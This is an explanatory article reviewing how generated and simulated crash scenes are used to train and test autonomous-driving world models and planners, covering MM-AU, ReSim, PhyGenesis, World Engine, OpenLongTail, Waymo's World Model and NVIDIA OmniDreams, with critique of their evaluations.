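The data that fixed this problem also came from the web. In *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) built MM-AU from YouTube, the Chinese video sites Bilibili and Tencent, and earlier accident collections. Its 11,727 videos cover 58 kinds of accident. Unlike Vista's footage, these videos were chosen because they showed crashes. The distinction between internet video and deployment data explains very little here.

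GEM's training data support the same conclusion. They included about 20 hours from two accident datasets, DoTA and CarCrashDataset, or 0.6 per cent of its driving footage. Fang and colleagues also used both datasets as sources for MM-AU, so GEM may have trained on some of the test scenes. It still generated only 12 per cent of the crashes, whereas the neutral model generated a crash in two out of five samples. Hassan and colleagues removed blurred clips before training, which may have excluded some crashes, but adding a few accidents to a large amount of ordinary driving footage seems to have little effect.

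About 86 per cent of the videos in MM-AU show sunny weather, and only 50 show a tunnel. The labels are also imperfect. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes a motorcycle accident whose end is marked at frame 140, although the motorcycle kept moving until frame 186. An error that large in the marked moment of impact would matter in a test that starts half a second before it, but the survey's example concerns the end of an accident and doesn't show how common such errors are.

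### What false alarms do to a rare event

A model trained on samples of which 41 per cent contain a crash might add crashes to calm scenes. The team tested for this with 50 calm clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes. The neutral model added a collision to 4 of the 50 MM-AU clips, or 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. On nuScenes, no model added a collision to more than 1 per cent of the clips.

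The 8 per cent figure suggests that the model did not merely learn to associate shaky dashcam pictures with collisions. Around 80 per cent of the MM-AU training samples were crashes, so a model that had done so would have produced a much higher figure. The nuScenes figure is harder to interpret because every nuScenes training clip ended safely. The model may have learned that pictures of that kind are safe, whatever is happening in them.

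For estimating risk, even 1 per cent is enormous. Suppose that one clip in 100,000 shows the last moments before a crash (another invented number), and that the model's success rate of 86 per cent holds:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Real crashes among the alarms | Estimated number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 0.86 | 8,000 | 1 in 9,300 | 8,000 times too high |
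| 1 per cent | 0.86 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1,000 times too high |

The neutral model no longer softens outcomes, but it predicts crashes at the wrong frequency. Vista would do no better, because its 2 per cent rate would produce about 22,000 false alarms for every true one.

An engineer could try to subtract the false alarms. If r is the share of real crashes that the model shows, f the false-alarm rate and m the share of all clips in which the model shows a crash, then the true crash rate is

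π = (m − f) / (r − f)

But f has to be known very precisely. Four false alarms in 50 clips are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 19 per cent. Even if the engineer knew f to within a tenth of a percentage point, the resulting error in π would be over a hundred times larger than π itself. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 116,000 just to make true and false alarms equally common, and showing that it had would take about 350,000 calm clips without a false alarm.

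Counting only scenes that already look dangerous would help, because crashes are much less rare among them. But the 50 test clips showed calm driving, and near misses are harder because they look like crashes until the last moment. Logs also contain many more near misses than crashes. The false-alarm rate on near misses could be well above 8 per cent, and a risk estimate would depend on that rate.

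### Choosing between two actions

The overall frequency of crashes matters less when a model is comparing two actions from the same scene, because it only has to give the dangerous action the lower score. If a false collision appears in both predicted futures, the model may still rank the actions correctly.

To turn each video into a score, the Wisconsin team used software that finds road users in the generated frames and estimates their distance from the car. The score is

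R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

T is higher the longer it takes for anything to come within a metre of the car. C rewards smooth driving. P rewards progress, unless the model predicts a conflict if the car drives on, in which case it rewards slowness. S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre. Otherwise it is 0.5 × t/4, where t is the number of seconds before something comes that close. If a pedestrian does so after one second, S falls to 0.125, and the car loses seven-eighths of its score however smoothly it drives.

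The team first tried this on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recordings of real driving. They picked 200 scenes in which two existing driving systems had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would average 0.959. Choices based on Vista's videos averaged 0.637, and those based on the neutral model's videos averaged 0.783. Since the worse paths scored between 0 and 0.2, these averages imply that Vista led to the right choice about 58 to 66 per cent of the time and the neutral model about 77 to 82 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for choosing at random. Every scene contained one bad option, though, so the test gives little evidence of how often the model would interfere when both options are fine.

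The field trials with the van and the pedestrian dummy tested this more directly. The team made six runs on a closed route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, at walking to jogging pace. From each run they took five images before the dummy started to cross and five while the driver was braking for it. For each image, the model had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's choice counted as correct.

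Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly every time and the neutral model 90 per cent of the time. During the crossing, Vista chose to brake only 30 per cent of the time, while the neutral model always did. In one of these scenes, driving on scored 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the neutral model's videos. With Vista's, they scored 0.75 and 0.59, because the dummy in its video kept its distance from the approaching van. Nobody hit the dummy, so these trials avoid the problem of the path that runs past the impact. That makes them better evidence than the 86 per cent figure that the neutral model had learned something usable, although 60 images from six slow runs are a small sample.

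These results don't show that the model can anticipate a hidden pedestrian. In three runs the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle, but braking was the correct answer only for images taken after it had begun to enter the van's path. A model that braked earlier because someone might be behind the vehicle would have been marked wrong. The neutral model made three errors, all by braking on the last image before the dummy moved, and the team regards them as mistakes on the safe side. Speed is also an obstacle to using the model on the road, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate a single video on one graphics processor.

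### Crashes from a scripted simulator

A conventional simulator can supply footage that dashcams can't, such as the same situation with and without braking. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) used the CARLA simulator for this purpose. An expert driving program drove each simulated car for one second, then a script took over for four. The script might steer the car off course, force a lane change, or disable the brakes and apply full throttle behind another vehicle. About half of the 88,000 CARLA clips showed such behaviour, and the rest showed competent driving. The team combined them with 85,000 clips of real driving from NAVSIM and 4 million from the YouTube collection that Vista had used.

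During training, ReSim always received the car's path with CARLA clips, but only half the time with NAVSIM clips. The frames before a scripted swerve give no sign that it is coming, and the team didn't want unexplained swerves to distort what the model learned about normal driving. This is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it also means that ReSim learned to show the results of a reckless manoeuvre when given one, which is different from predicting a hazard unprompted.

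Yang and colleagues also trained a version without the simulated CARLA clips. They tested both versions on real driving from Waymo's public dataset, which neither version was trained on, by comparing the car's motion in the generated video with the path the model was given. The error was 1.18 without the clips and 0.86 with them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. Even real video scores 0.58, because the software that estimates motion from video is imperfect, so the clips removed roughly half of the avoidable error.

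The gain in choosing between actions was smaller. On 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes, where one of two driving systems failed and the other succeeded, ReSim scored 69.7 out of 100 without the CARLA clips and 74.1 with them. Perfect choices would have scored 94.2, and averaging the two proposed paths scored 66.8. Even the 69.7 may partly depend on CARLA, because the network that judged the videos was trained only on CARLA clips and that simulator's penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar faults. None of these measures shows how often the videos include a crash when they should.

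Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories*, object that ReSim's simulated data have one camera view and record only the car's own path. Dashcam accident videos have a similar limitation, and their picture quality is poor. The team therefore recorded about 31 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator, with six cameras arranged as in nuScenes. They made either the camera car or a nearby vehicle drive at a random speed, along a route shifted sideways, or both, until it hit something or left the road. They kept 9.7 hours of crashes and similar events and trained their model on these together with 4.6 hours of nuScenes, sampling about equally from each.

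Their system, PhyGenesis, also corrects the cars' paths before it generates any video. A planning program may produce paths that put two cars in the same space, and a video generator that follows those paths will show one car melting into the other. To train the correction, the team took simulated crashes and replaced each car's motion after the impact with a straight path at its old speed, as if the cars had passed through each other. They then trained a network to recover the motion the simulator had recorded. In one example, the original path ran through a guardrail, and the corrected path hit the guardrail and stopped there. For crashes involving the camera car, the average path error fell from 1.78 to 0.65.

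The ablations suggest that this path correction matters at least as much as training the video generator on crashes. On the camera-car crashes, the standard distance between generated and reference footage was 72 for the full system, 82 without CARLA clips in the generator's training, and 117 without the correction. The score for physical plausibility was 0.71 with or without the CARLA clips, and 0.65 without the correction. For crashes caused by a neighbouring car, the two omissions worsened the footage about equally. The correction network also learned from CARLA crashes, so the comparison understates the simulator's overall contribution. Viewers preferred the full system's videos, but each preference score comes from only five scenes.

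Both projects depend on CARLA simulating crashes accurately. Fang and colleagues doubt that simulation tools can easily reproduce how real accidents unfold. If cars in the simulator rebound too far or stop too suddenly, a world model trained on them will learn the same errors, and realistic paint and reflections will make those errors harder to notice. The scripts also determine which kinds of accidents are simulated. A car with disabled brakes and full throttle is easy to program, but it poorly represents a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds. Both projects cause their crashes by tampering with a vehicle, and neither causes one by sending a pedestrian out from behind a van.

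PhyGenesis's main crash tests can't expose any errors the model copied from the CARLA simulator. Zhou and colleagues scored it against other CARLA clips, restyled to look like nuScenes footage, so reproducing the simulator's mistakes would raise its score. The researchers also sped up the camera car in real nuScenes scenes until its path led to a collision. PhyGenesis again did better than earlier models, but no recording exists of what the real cars would have done, and the judges could only say which video looked more plausible.

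## Do rare scenes built from real logs make driving systems safer?

To find out whether training on generated crashes would prevent real ones, engineers have to train a driving system on generated scenes and count its collisions. Viewers can't tell this from how plausible a crash looks. In *World Engine* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues at institutions including the University of Hong Kong and Huawei ran this test with scenes rebuilt from real logs. They trained a planner, a network that turns camera images into a path for the car.

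The method avoids much of the survivorship bias in driving logs. A recorded driver may have let a merging car in without trouble, but the planner may choose a different path through the same traffic, and a simulator can test whether that path ends in a collision.

### How a safe drive becomes a dangerous scene

The team trained a planner to imitate human drivers, using about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset. They then ran the planner on the same scenes in a simple simulator that represents vehicles as boxes on a map. The car followed its planned path while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A scene counted as a failure if the car's box overlapped another box or left the road. The planner failed in 5,340 scenes, roughly a tenth of the total. The team calls these scenes long-tail events, although a scene where one planner fails need not be rare on the road.

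The planner needs camera images, so the team rebuilt these scenes with Gaussian splatting, fitting the translucent blobs to the recorded images and lidar measurements. Each blob has a position, orientation, size and opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. To draw a pixel, the program takes the blobs along that line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and adds up their colours:

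C = Σ c_i · α_i · Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j)

Here c_i is the colour of blob i and α_i is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets through the blobs in front of blob i. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the first supplies 60 per cent of the pixel's colour and the second supplies 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Whatever lies behind them supplies the remaining 20 per cent. The software adjusts the blobs until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

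Each vehicle has its own set of blobs, so the simulator can move it without moving part of the street with it. The camera can move too, though the images still get worse far from the recorded route.

Unlike a video generator, this renderer doesn't affect what happens in the scene. Separate software moves the vehicles and checks whether their bounding boxes overlap, so an obstacle can't fade away just before impact. This removes one common cause of simulated outcomes being milder than they should be. The simulation stops at first contact, so it doesn't have to model the crash itself accurately.

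Next, the team varied the traffic with a diffusion model that generates paths instead of pictures. The model learned to remove noise from recorded positions, headings and speeds, given a map of the lanes. The team steered it by fixing a vehicle's past and its end point, and the model filled in the movement between them.

For some variations on the recorded event, they shifted the end points of nearby road users by up to a metre. For others, they picked one of the car's nearest neighbours and sent it to within a metre or two of where the car itself was heading, so that their paths were likely to conflict. The software threw out variations that began with an unavoidable collision or took a vehicle off the road.

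Finally, the planner drove through these scenes and learned from a reward. At each step the reward is

r = r_col · r_road · (5·r_prog + 5·r_ttc + 2·r_comf) / 12

The whole reward is 0 if the car collides with a moving road user (r_col = 0) or leaves the drivable area (r_road = 0). Hitting a stationary object once halves the reward. The remaining terms reward making progress along the route, staying more than a second away from a collision, and driving comfortably. A stationary car in no danger gets 7/12, while a car that makes full progress but hits a cyclist gets 0.

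Because training on hard scenes alone could make the planner worse at ordinary driving, the team mixed in ordinary logged driving and penalised the planner for straying too far from its original behaviour. The generated set contained 31,508 frames. Post-training took 11 hours, compared with 179 for the original training.

### What changed in 288 hard scenes

The test used 288 scenes from a separate part of nuPlan, chosen because planners were likely to fail in them. Each run lasted four seconds, and the planner succeeded if it caused no collision and stayed on the road. The other vehicles followed a simple rule-based model that kept them in their lanes and adjusted their speed to the gap ahead.

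The team compared the full method with several simpler kinds of further training. In the table, progress measures how far the car got along its route, and both scores combine safety, progress and comfort. Higher is better in every column.

| Further training | Success, rare scenes (%) | Progress, rare scenes | Closed-loop score, rare scenes | Open-loop score, rare scenes | Open-loop score, common scenes |
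|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.66 | 46.71 | 60.98 | 47.14 | 85.64 |
| Imitation of drivers in rare logs | 74.51 | 47.59 | 61.87 | 52.55 | 87.50 |
| Reinforcement learning on common logs | 69.63 | 51.02 | 60.21 | 49.36 | 87.69 |
| Reinforcement learning on rare logs | 73.35 | 51.86 | 62.78 | 59.20 | 88.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on synthetic replays of rare scenes | 87.20 | 32.49 | 63.22 | 62.69 | 82.61 |
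| Reinforcement learning in reactive rare scenes, without the traffic model | 77.96 | 56.74 | 67.33 | 61.88 | 88.53 |
| Full World Engine method | 88.89 | 47.66 | 70.12 | 59.83 | 88.95 |

With the full method, failures fell from about 76 to 32, far too large a drop to be due to chance. Training on common logs lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points, or only a dozen scenes. That drop could be due to chance, but more training on ordinary driving clearly did not help.

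Reinforcement learning on recorded rare scenes raised the planner's open-loop score on rare scenes from 47.14 to 59.20 but left its closed-loop success rate about flat, so the open-loop score alone would have overstated the gain in safety. In the open-loop test, the planner makes one plan from the human driver's recorded position. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives, and its small errors take the car to positions the human never occupied, where the log has no images. The planner had probably learned to make a better first plan without learning to recover from its own mistakes.

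The synthetic replays produced nearly the highest success rate but by far the lowest progress. A planner can pass a four-second test by braking hard and waiting, because success requires only that the car cause no collision and stay on the road. Training on replays may well encourage this, because the other road users repeat fixed movements and don't slow down to let the car in. If the planner edges into a gap, it gets hit in training where a real driver might have made room, but it can still earn 7/12 of the reward by waiting. The team didn't test this explanation, but the planner's score on common scenes also fell, as one would expect if it had become too cautious in general.

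Zeng and Dong warn in their survey that post-training can push a driving system towards conservative behaviour, which may make it worse in complicated traffic. The full method's results show some sign of this too. Adding the traffic model to reactive scenes raised success from 77.96 to 88.89 per cent, but progress dropped from 56.74 to 47.66, so some of the extra safety probably came from slower driving. But caution alone can't explain the overall improvement, because the final planner made slightly more progress than the original one and failed less than half as often.

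### Huawei's production system and 200 km in Shanghai

The team also applied the method to Huawei's driving system, versions of which run in more than a million vehicles. They trained the base planner on about 80,000 hours of driving from over 100 cities. For post-training, they combined a million generated clips with five million clips of common driving. They then tested the base and post-trained planners in simulated scenarios of about 20 seconds each, using the same computer as the production car.

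| Scenarios | Number of cases | Event | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Collisions with vehicles cutting in | 45.5 |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | Dangerously short time to collision | 13.4 |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions at intersections | 24.1 |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8 |
| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with moving objects | 13.2 |
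| Common driving | 10,986 | Collisions with stationary objects | 20.0 |

These results matter because the base planner had already learned from far more driving than the nuPlan planner. The post-trained version also crashed less in common scenarios, which suggests that improving on cut-ins hadn't made it worse at other driving. But these are relative reductions, so their reliability depends on the number of collisions. A fall from 11 collisions to 6 is a reduction of 45.5 per cent, and so is a fall from 110 to 60, but only the second would be convincing.

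The road test covered about 200 km in Shanghai. The car drove a 65 km route of urban motorways and elevated roads twice by day, and a 70 km route through town and residential streets once at night. The post-trained planner needed no intervention, and the base planner needed one, when a car in the next lane began to merge, apparently without noticing the test car approaching from behind. The base planner tried to accelerate, and the other driver had to abandon the lane change. In a similar situation, the post-trained planner adjusted its speed early, and neither car had to swerve.

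One intervention is almost no basis for comparing the two planners. If they were equally safe, a single intervention would be equally likely to happen with either, so half of all such tests would favour the new version. The planners also met different traffic, and 200 km is much too short to measure how often a rare event happens. The team calls the cut-in a genuine test of generalisation because that exact encounter can't have been in the training logs, but cut-ins are one of the types of event that the method deliberately generates.

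### Is it worth 14 times more driving data?

The *World Engine* team trained planners on between 12,000 and 103,000 scenes, and post-training a 50,000-scene planner made it outperform the one trained on about twice as many. The project's website claims a larger gain, "equivalent" to 14 times more training data, while the paper gives about ten times in its main text and 14 in a caption. The team got the 14-fold figure by extrapolating the trend in performance as training data increased to about 700,000 scenes, roughly seven times the largest set they tried.

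The estimate of how much ordinary driving data would match the post-training depends heavily on the slope of the curve. For example, if each doubling of the data added 4 percentage points to the success rate, a gain of 15.2 points would take 3.8 doublings, or about 14 times the data. At 5 points per doubling, it would take about 8 times the data, and at 3 points, about 34 times. On rare scenes the measured gains were already levelling off, so no amount of ordinary driving may be enough to match the post-training. However, a company with ten times the data might train a larger network, which might learn more from the data than this one, which has 58.3 million parameters.

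A more serious objection is that the public benchmark uses the same simulator as the training. The post-trained planner was trained on images rendered from Gaussian splats, while the original planner was trained only on real photographs, so part of the gain could come from adapting to the renderer. But in the table, training in reactive scenes without the traffic model also used rendered images and raised the success rate by only 4.3 points, so most of the 15-point gain must have another source.

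The planner might still have learned other peculiarities of the simulator, such as how its vehicles react when someone gets in their way. The scoring also favours the method, because it measures much of what the planner was trained to improve. The closed-loop score uses almost the same formula as the reward, and the success rate depends on collisions and leaving the road, which can wipe out the reward. These scores don't show whether the planner would do as well by another standard, such as how often it forces other drivers to brake.

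### Scenes aimed at one planner

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that avoids the shared-simulator problem. Its training scenes came from a video generator, and its tests ran in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that renders scenes by a different method.

They first checked why existing planners crash. In 95.9 per cent of its collisions, a planner called DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle beforehand but responded badly, so clearer pictures of dangerous vehicles would have helped little.

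To find scenes that expose such failures, the team needed to know how a small change in another car's steering would alter the planner's response. Working this out through rendered video would have taken too much computing time, at about 1.4 hours per scene on a graphics processor. The team instead copied the planner's decision-making part and gave the copy the positions of road users directly. A search then adjusted the other car's movements until they threatened the planner's chosen path. Separate software looked for a safe escape from each of these attacks. The team dropped the roughly 15 per cent that had none, because the planner could have learned nothing useful from them.

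The team rendered just 50 scenes for each planner and trained it to follow the escapes, with ordinary driving mixed in. DiffusionDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent, and SparseDrive's fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent. DiffusionDrive improved much less with other scenes. Fifty scenes with scripted hazards reduced its collision rate only to 34.3 per cent, and 50 scenes aimed at SparseDrive reduced it to 30.8 per cent.

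These results make it less likely that World Engine's gains come only from a shared simulator. They also suggest that a generated set of dangerous scenes can go out of date, because a new planner will have different weaknesses. This is a problem for World Engine too, which used only one round of post-training because repeated rounds tended to destabilise its small planner.

### A truck that looks like a hedge

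A planner can't avoid a vehicle it doesn't recognise. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a truck loaded with large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. The team, most of whom work at the Chinese company Meituan, found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

Their world model generates multi-camera video and matching lidar scans. An engineer specifies each object's category, sets its position with a three-dimensional box, and sets its appearance with a reference picture and a written description. Training on general driving data alone did not make the model generate rare objects reliably, so the team tuned it separately for the tree truck. Half of the tuning samples came from the few truck clips and half from ordinary driving. To preserve the model's ability to generate everything else, they left the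 original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights for a few hundred steps.

The team then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips. They used the combined set to train a detector, which finds vehicles and other objects around the car. Recall is the share of the labelled tree trucks that the detector found, and mean average precision summarises its accuracy on the regular test set:

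| Training data for the detector | Recall, tree-hauling trucks (%) | Mean average precision, regular test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0 | 66.7 |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7 | 66.8 |

The detector found 69 of the test's 99 labelled boxes, up from one. It could in theory have done so by labelling other large objects, such as bushes, as trucks, but widespread false alarms would probably have lowered its accuracy on the regular test set, and that accuracy didn't change.

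It is less certain how well the detector would do with a tree truck it hasn't seen before. Since so few clips exist, the 99 boxes probably show only a handful of vehicles, each in many frames, and some may come from the same footage that tuned the generator. The comparison also lacks a control in which the detector trains on the few real truck clips repeated many times. Without it, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from generating new scenes rather than from showing the truck more often.

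A handful of real clips may therefore be enough to build a useful training set for a rare object with a distinctive look. The experiment measured only detection, so it did not test whether a car that detects the truck would also decide correctly what to do about a branch hanging over the lane. Cheng and colleagues list closed-loop tests with a planner as future work.

### Synthetic and recorded rare drives compared

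Most dashcams record only the view ahead, while many planners are designed for input from several cameras. Generators can fill in the missing views, but they often need more information than a dashcam provides. For example, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) generates training video from structured descriptions of a scene, such as a road map and the positions of vehicles.

In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only the front video to estimate how the camera moved, then generate matching side and rear views. They used the results to train Alpamayo R1, a driving model that takes four camera views, and tested it on 53 rare events in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim.

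The team also had rare drives with real side views, so they could make a direct comparison. All the trained versions in the table also learned from the same 10,000 ordinary drives. "Nvidia" and "Waymo" refer to rare drives from those companies' public datasets, and the numbers are AlpaSim's driving scores, where higher is better.

| Additional training | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
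|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 |
| Ordinary drives only | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 |
| With recorded Nvidia | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 |
| With synthetic Nvidia | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| With recorded Nvidia and Waymo | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.958 | 0.736 |
| With synthetic Nvidia and Waymo | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 |

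Liu and colleagues emphasise that the score rose from 0.534 to 0.748 with synthetic Nvidia data, but ordinary drives alone raised it to 0.716, about 85 per cent of that gain. Compared with ordinary drives, the synthetic data improved scores only at complex intersections and slightly lowered them for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. The recorded Nvidia drives improved scores in all four categories, though the gain in work zones was negligible.

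Collision rates appear to differ more, falling from 58.8 per cent with no additional training to 11.1 per cent with ordinary drives and zero with either kind of Nvidia data. Rates of 5.6 and 11.1 per cent elsewhere in the results match one and two collisions in 18, so the drop from 11.1 per cent to zero may be a difference of only two collisions. That drop and differences of one or two hundredths in the scores could easily be chance.

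Adding Waymo's drives lowered the score at complex intersections with both recorded and synthetic data, so the drop comes from what the drives contain rather than from the generated views. Nvidia's rare drives include 671 examples in which cones, closures or temporary routes override the usual lanes, and 62 in which a worker or police officer directs traffic. Waymo's include 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Training on more normal intersections probably taught the model to follow painted lanes where it should have followed the cones.

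Only the two side views in the "synthetic" data are generated. The front view is always real footage, and the planner's fourth view is a crop of it. If a cyclist swerves ahead of the car, a real camera recorded the swerve. The experiment shows that generated side views can largely replace recorded ones, which would make a great deal of dashcam video usable, but it doesn't show that a model can generate the rare event itself.

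Even the side views are rough approximations. In scenes the generator had not trained on, the typical error per pixel was more than a fifth of the full brightness range. The planner still did nearly as well with them as with real side views, so either it needs only rough information about what is beside the car, or it depends mainly on the view ahead.

### Implausible danger and narrow danger

Hazards invented for training a car may be unrealistic or too similar to one another. Zeng and Dong point to a considerable gap between purely synthetic simulators and real driving. They also argue that generating more data doesn't guarantee better results, and that the data needs diversity that engineers can control. The drop at complex intersections supports this argument, since a larger training set with the wrong mix of scenes made the car perform worse.

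World Engine starts every scene from a recorded street and recorded traffic, which gives it some protection against unrealistic scenes. The conflicts it deliberately creates are less natural. Real drivers sometimes cut in, but they seldom aim for the exact spot that another car is about to occupy. A planner trained on too many such drivers might learn to brake for cars that pose no threat. The planner made less progress after the traffic model was added, which fits this concern. But its score on common nuPlan scenes rose slightly, and Huawei's version had fewer collisions in common driving, so any such effect can't have been severe.

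The narrow range of scenes looks like the bigger problem. To keep its traffic realistic, World Engine pushes overlapping vehicles apart, pulls stray ones back towards the nearest lane, and discards scenes in which a vehicle leaves the road. These rules remove a lot of unrealistic traffic, but also some realistic emergencies. For instance, a planner trained this way gets little practice with two cars colliding ahead of it, or a car skidding across a verge into its path. Seyam and colleagues use one attacking vehicle per scene and no pedestrians or cyclists. With one attacker and no cross traffic, braking is often enough. In a side experiment on scripted scenes, a planner that learned always to brake had a collision rate of 33.1 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for one that learned the calculated escapes.

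The approach is still weakest for pedestrians and cyclists. *World Engine* acknowledges that its traffic model doesn't reproduce their behaviour well, and the collision figures for Huawei's rare scenarios improved least for these two groups.

The team also states that its method cannot discover types of scenario that the fleet has never recorded. If a woman was walking along the pavement near the parked van when the fleet car went by, the traffic model could produce a variation in which she walks into the road. But neither of its two ways of choosing end points adds people, so if the pavement was empty, it stays empty in every variation.

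## Does general video knowledge cover hazards a fleet has never met?

A general video generator can put a pedestrian on an empty pavement, which World Engine can't do because it starts from recorded traffic. Some developers therefore see the web as a broader source than a company's own logs. Waymo made this case in February 2026, when it introduced its simulator, the Waymo World Model. The company started from Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates photorealistic places for a user to move through, instead of training only on its own road data.

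Arithmetic supports the argument. If a hazard occurs once in a billion miles, a fleet that has driven 200 million miles, about Waymo's total at the time, has only an 18 per cent chance of having met it. American drivers together cover roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so they would meet it about 3,000 times. If they posted video of one in a hundred of those encounters, the web would gain 30 clips a year.

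For those clips to help, the simulator has to learn from them what happens next, and then produce the data that a particular car's sensors would record.

### From web video to lidar

Waymo describes Genie 3's training data only as an extremely large and diverse set of videos. Ordinary video contains no lidar, so Waymo post-trained the model to produce both lidar and camera images in the format its cars record. The hope is that the model can combine what it learned from the web about how an elephant looks with what it learned, presumably from Waymo's logs, about how solid objects reflect laser pulses. If that works, it can generate lidar for an elephant even if no Waymo car has ever passed one.

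Engineers control the simulation through driving actions, scene layout and language. They can use driving actions to replay a moment when the car gave way and find out whether it could safely have gone first. Layout control lets them set the roads, traffic lights and behaviour of other road users. They can use a written prompt to change the weather or time of day, or to describe a whole scene.

Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in the stagnant water. They show that the model can depict hazards on request, which general video generators also do well. None of the captions describes the Waymo car getting hit or losing control, so the examples provide little evidence about whether the model makes outcomes milder than they would really be.

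The system can also convert dashcam or phone footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo says this gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because the scene comes from actual footage, which implies that scenes generated from text are less reliable. The published conversions show scenery in Norway, Utah and Death Valley, but the same method could presumably convert videos of crashes. The model would then only have to generate the other views and the lidar, because a real camera would have recorded the crash itself.

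### What NVIDIA tested

NVIDIA has published much more about a similar system. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a simulator that also began as a general video model, a version of Cosmos. The team trained it further on 16,600 hours of driving logs, then on another 4,944 hours with more accurate labels. Test drivers recorded this footage in 15 countries, in cars with seven cameras. The team also searched the logs for conditions that rarely appeared in them, such as construction zones and unusual weather, and gave those clips extra weight.

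OmniDreams generates the video, while the AlpaSim simulator tracks where everything is. At each step, OmniDreams receives a map with lane lines and a box for every road user, a written prompt about weather and lighting, and its own recent frames. A hazard therefore stays in the simulation even if it fades from the video, as in World Engine.

However, the prompt affects only how the scene looks. If an engineer asks for a flood, the model may draw deep water, but a separate physics program moves the car. Unless someone changes that program too, the car will presumably drive through the water as if the road were dry.

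The first set of tests, reported in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, ran a vehicle detector on 1,000 generated clips. The detector scored 0.400 on video from the final model and 0.378 on video from a slower version that generates a whole clip at once. The comparison doesn't include a score for the original footage, so it doesn't show how much detail the generator loses. The clips came from a held-out set that deliberately included railway crossings, construction zones and accident scenes, but the published scores average over all of them and could hide a failure in any one category.

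The generated video also gets worse as a simulation runs. In a 20-second run, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real footage rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. With an earlier training method, it reached 409.2. A hazard that takes 15 seconds to develop would still appear in much poorer video than one at the start.

For the closed-loop test, the team ran four planners through 501 recorded scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, which renders Gaussian-splat reconstructions. The planners ranked in the same order both times, which NVIDIA regards as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world. But the test was fairly easy, because three of the four planners were the same driving model with four, two or one of its cameras, and any decent simulator should show that a car drives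 worse with fewer cameras.

The test also counted a collision or road departure only when the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, where the reconstruction resembles the real drive closely enough to serve as a reference. But an American freeway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so a car that moved two lanes from that path, as often happens in emergency manoeuvres, could hit something without affecting the score.

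For routes away from the recorded path, the team compared only how the footage looked. NuRec's image quality fell quickly with distance from the path, while OmniDreams's held up much better, which supports Waymo's complaint about reconstructions. Nobody had filmed the new routes, so the team compared generated clips as a group with recorded clips as a group. A believable street with the wrong obstacle in it could therefore score well.

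In this test, OmniDreams generated video in blocks of 533 milliseconds, and every road user's movement stayed fixed until the next block. A car at 50 km/h covers 7.4 metres in that time, which is a large error when testing whether it can stop for someone who suddenly steps into the road.

The team also tried to add objects that driving logs lack, such as uncommon animals. When they painted one into the first frame, the video often went wrong because the map had no box for it. They then trained a variant with some of the boxes for moving road users removed at random, so that the model had to work out the movement from the pictures. This variant has to use general video knowledge to predict where an animal will go, because no box gives its path. But the team shows only example pictures and doesn't score whether the animals moved realistically. An object without a box also has no position in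 the simulation software, so the software presumably can't detect when the car hits it.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) has a similar gap. It shows tigers and horses on the road only in sample images, and its scores come from ordinary driving in nuScenes.

Another result suggests that OmniDreams learned something useful for driving. NVIDIA turned the model into a planner and compared it with Alpamayo 1.5, which is about five times larger. Over 574 scenes, the planner's collision rate was 4.2 per cent, against 6.9 per cent for Alpamayo. Most of the improvement came from fewer rear collisions. The frontal collision rate was 0.9 per cent against 1.0, a difference of about one scene.

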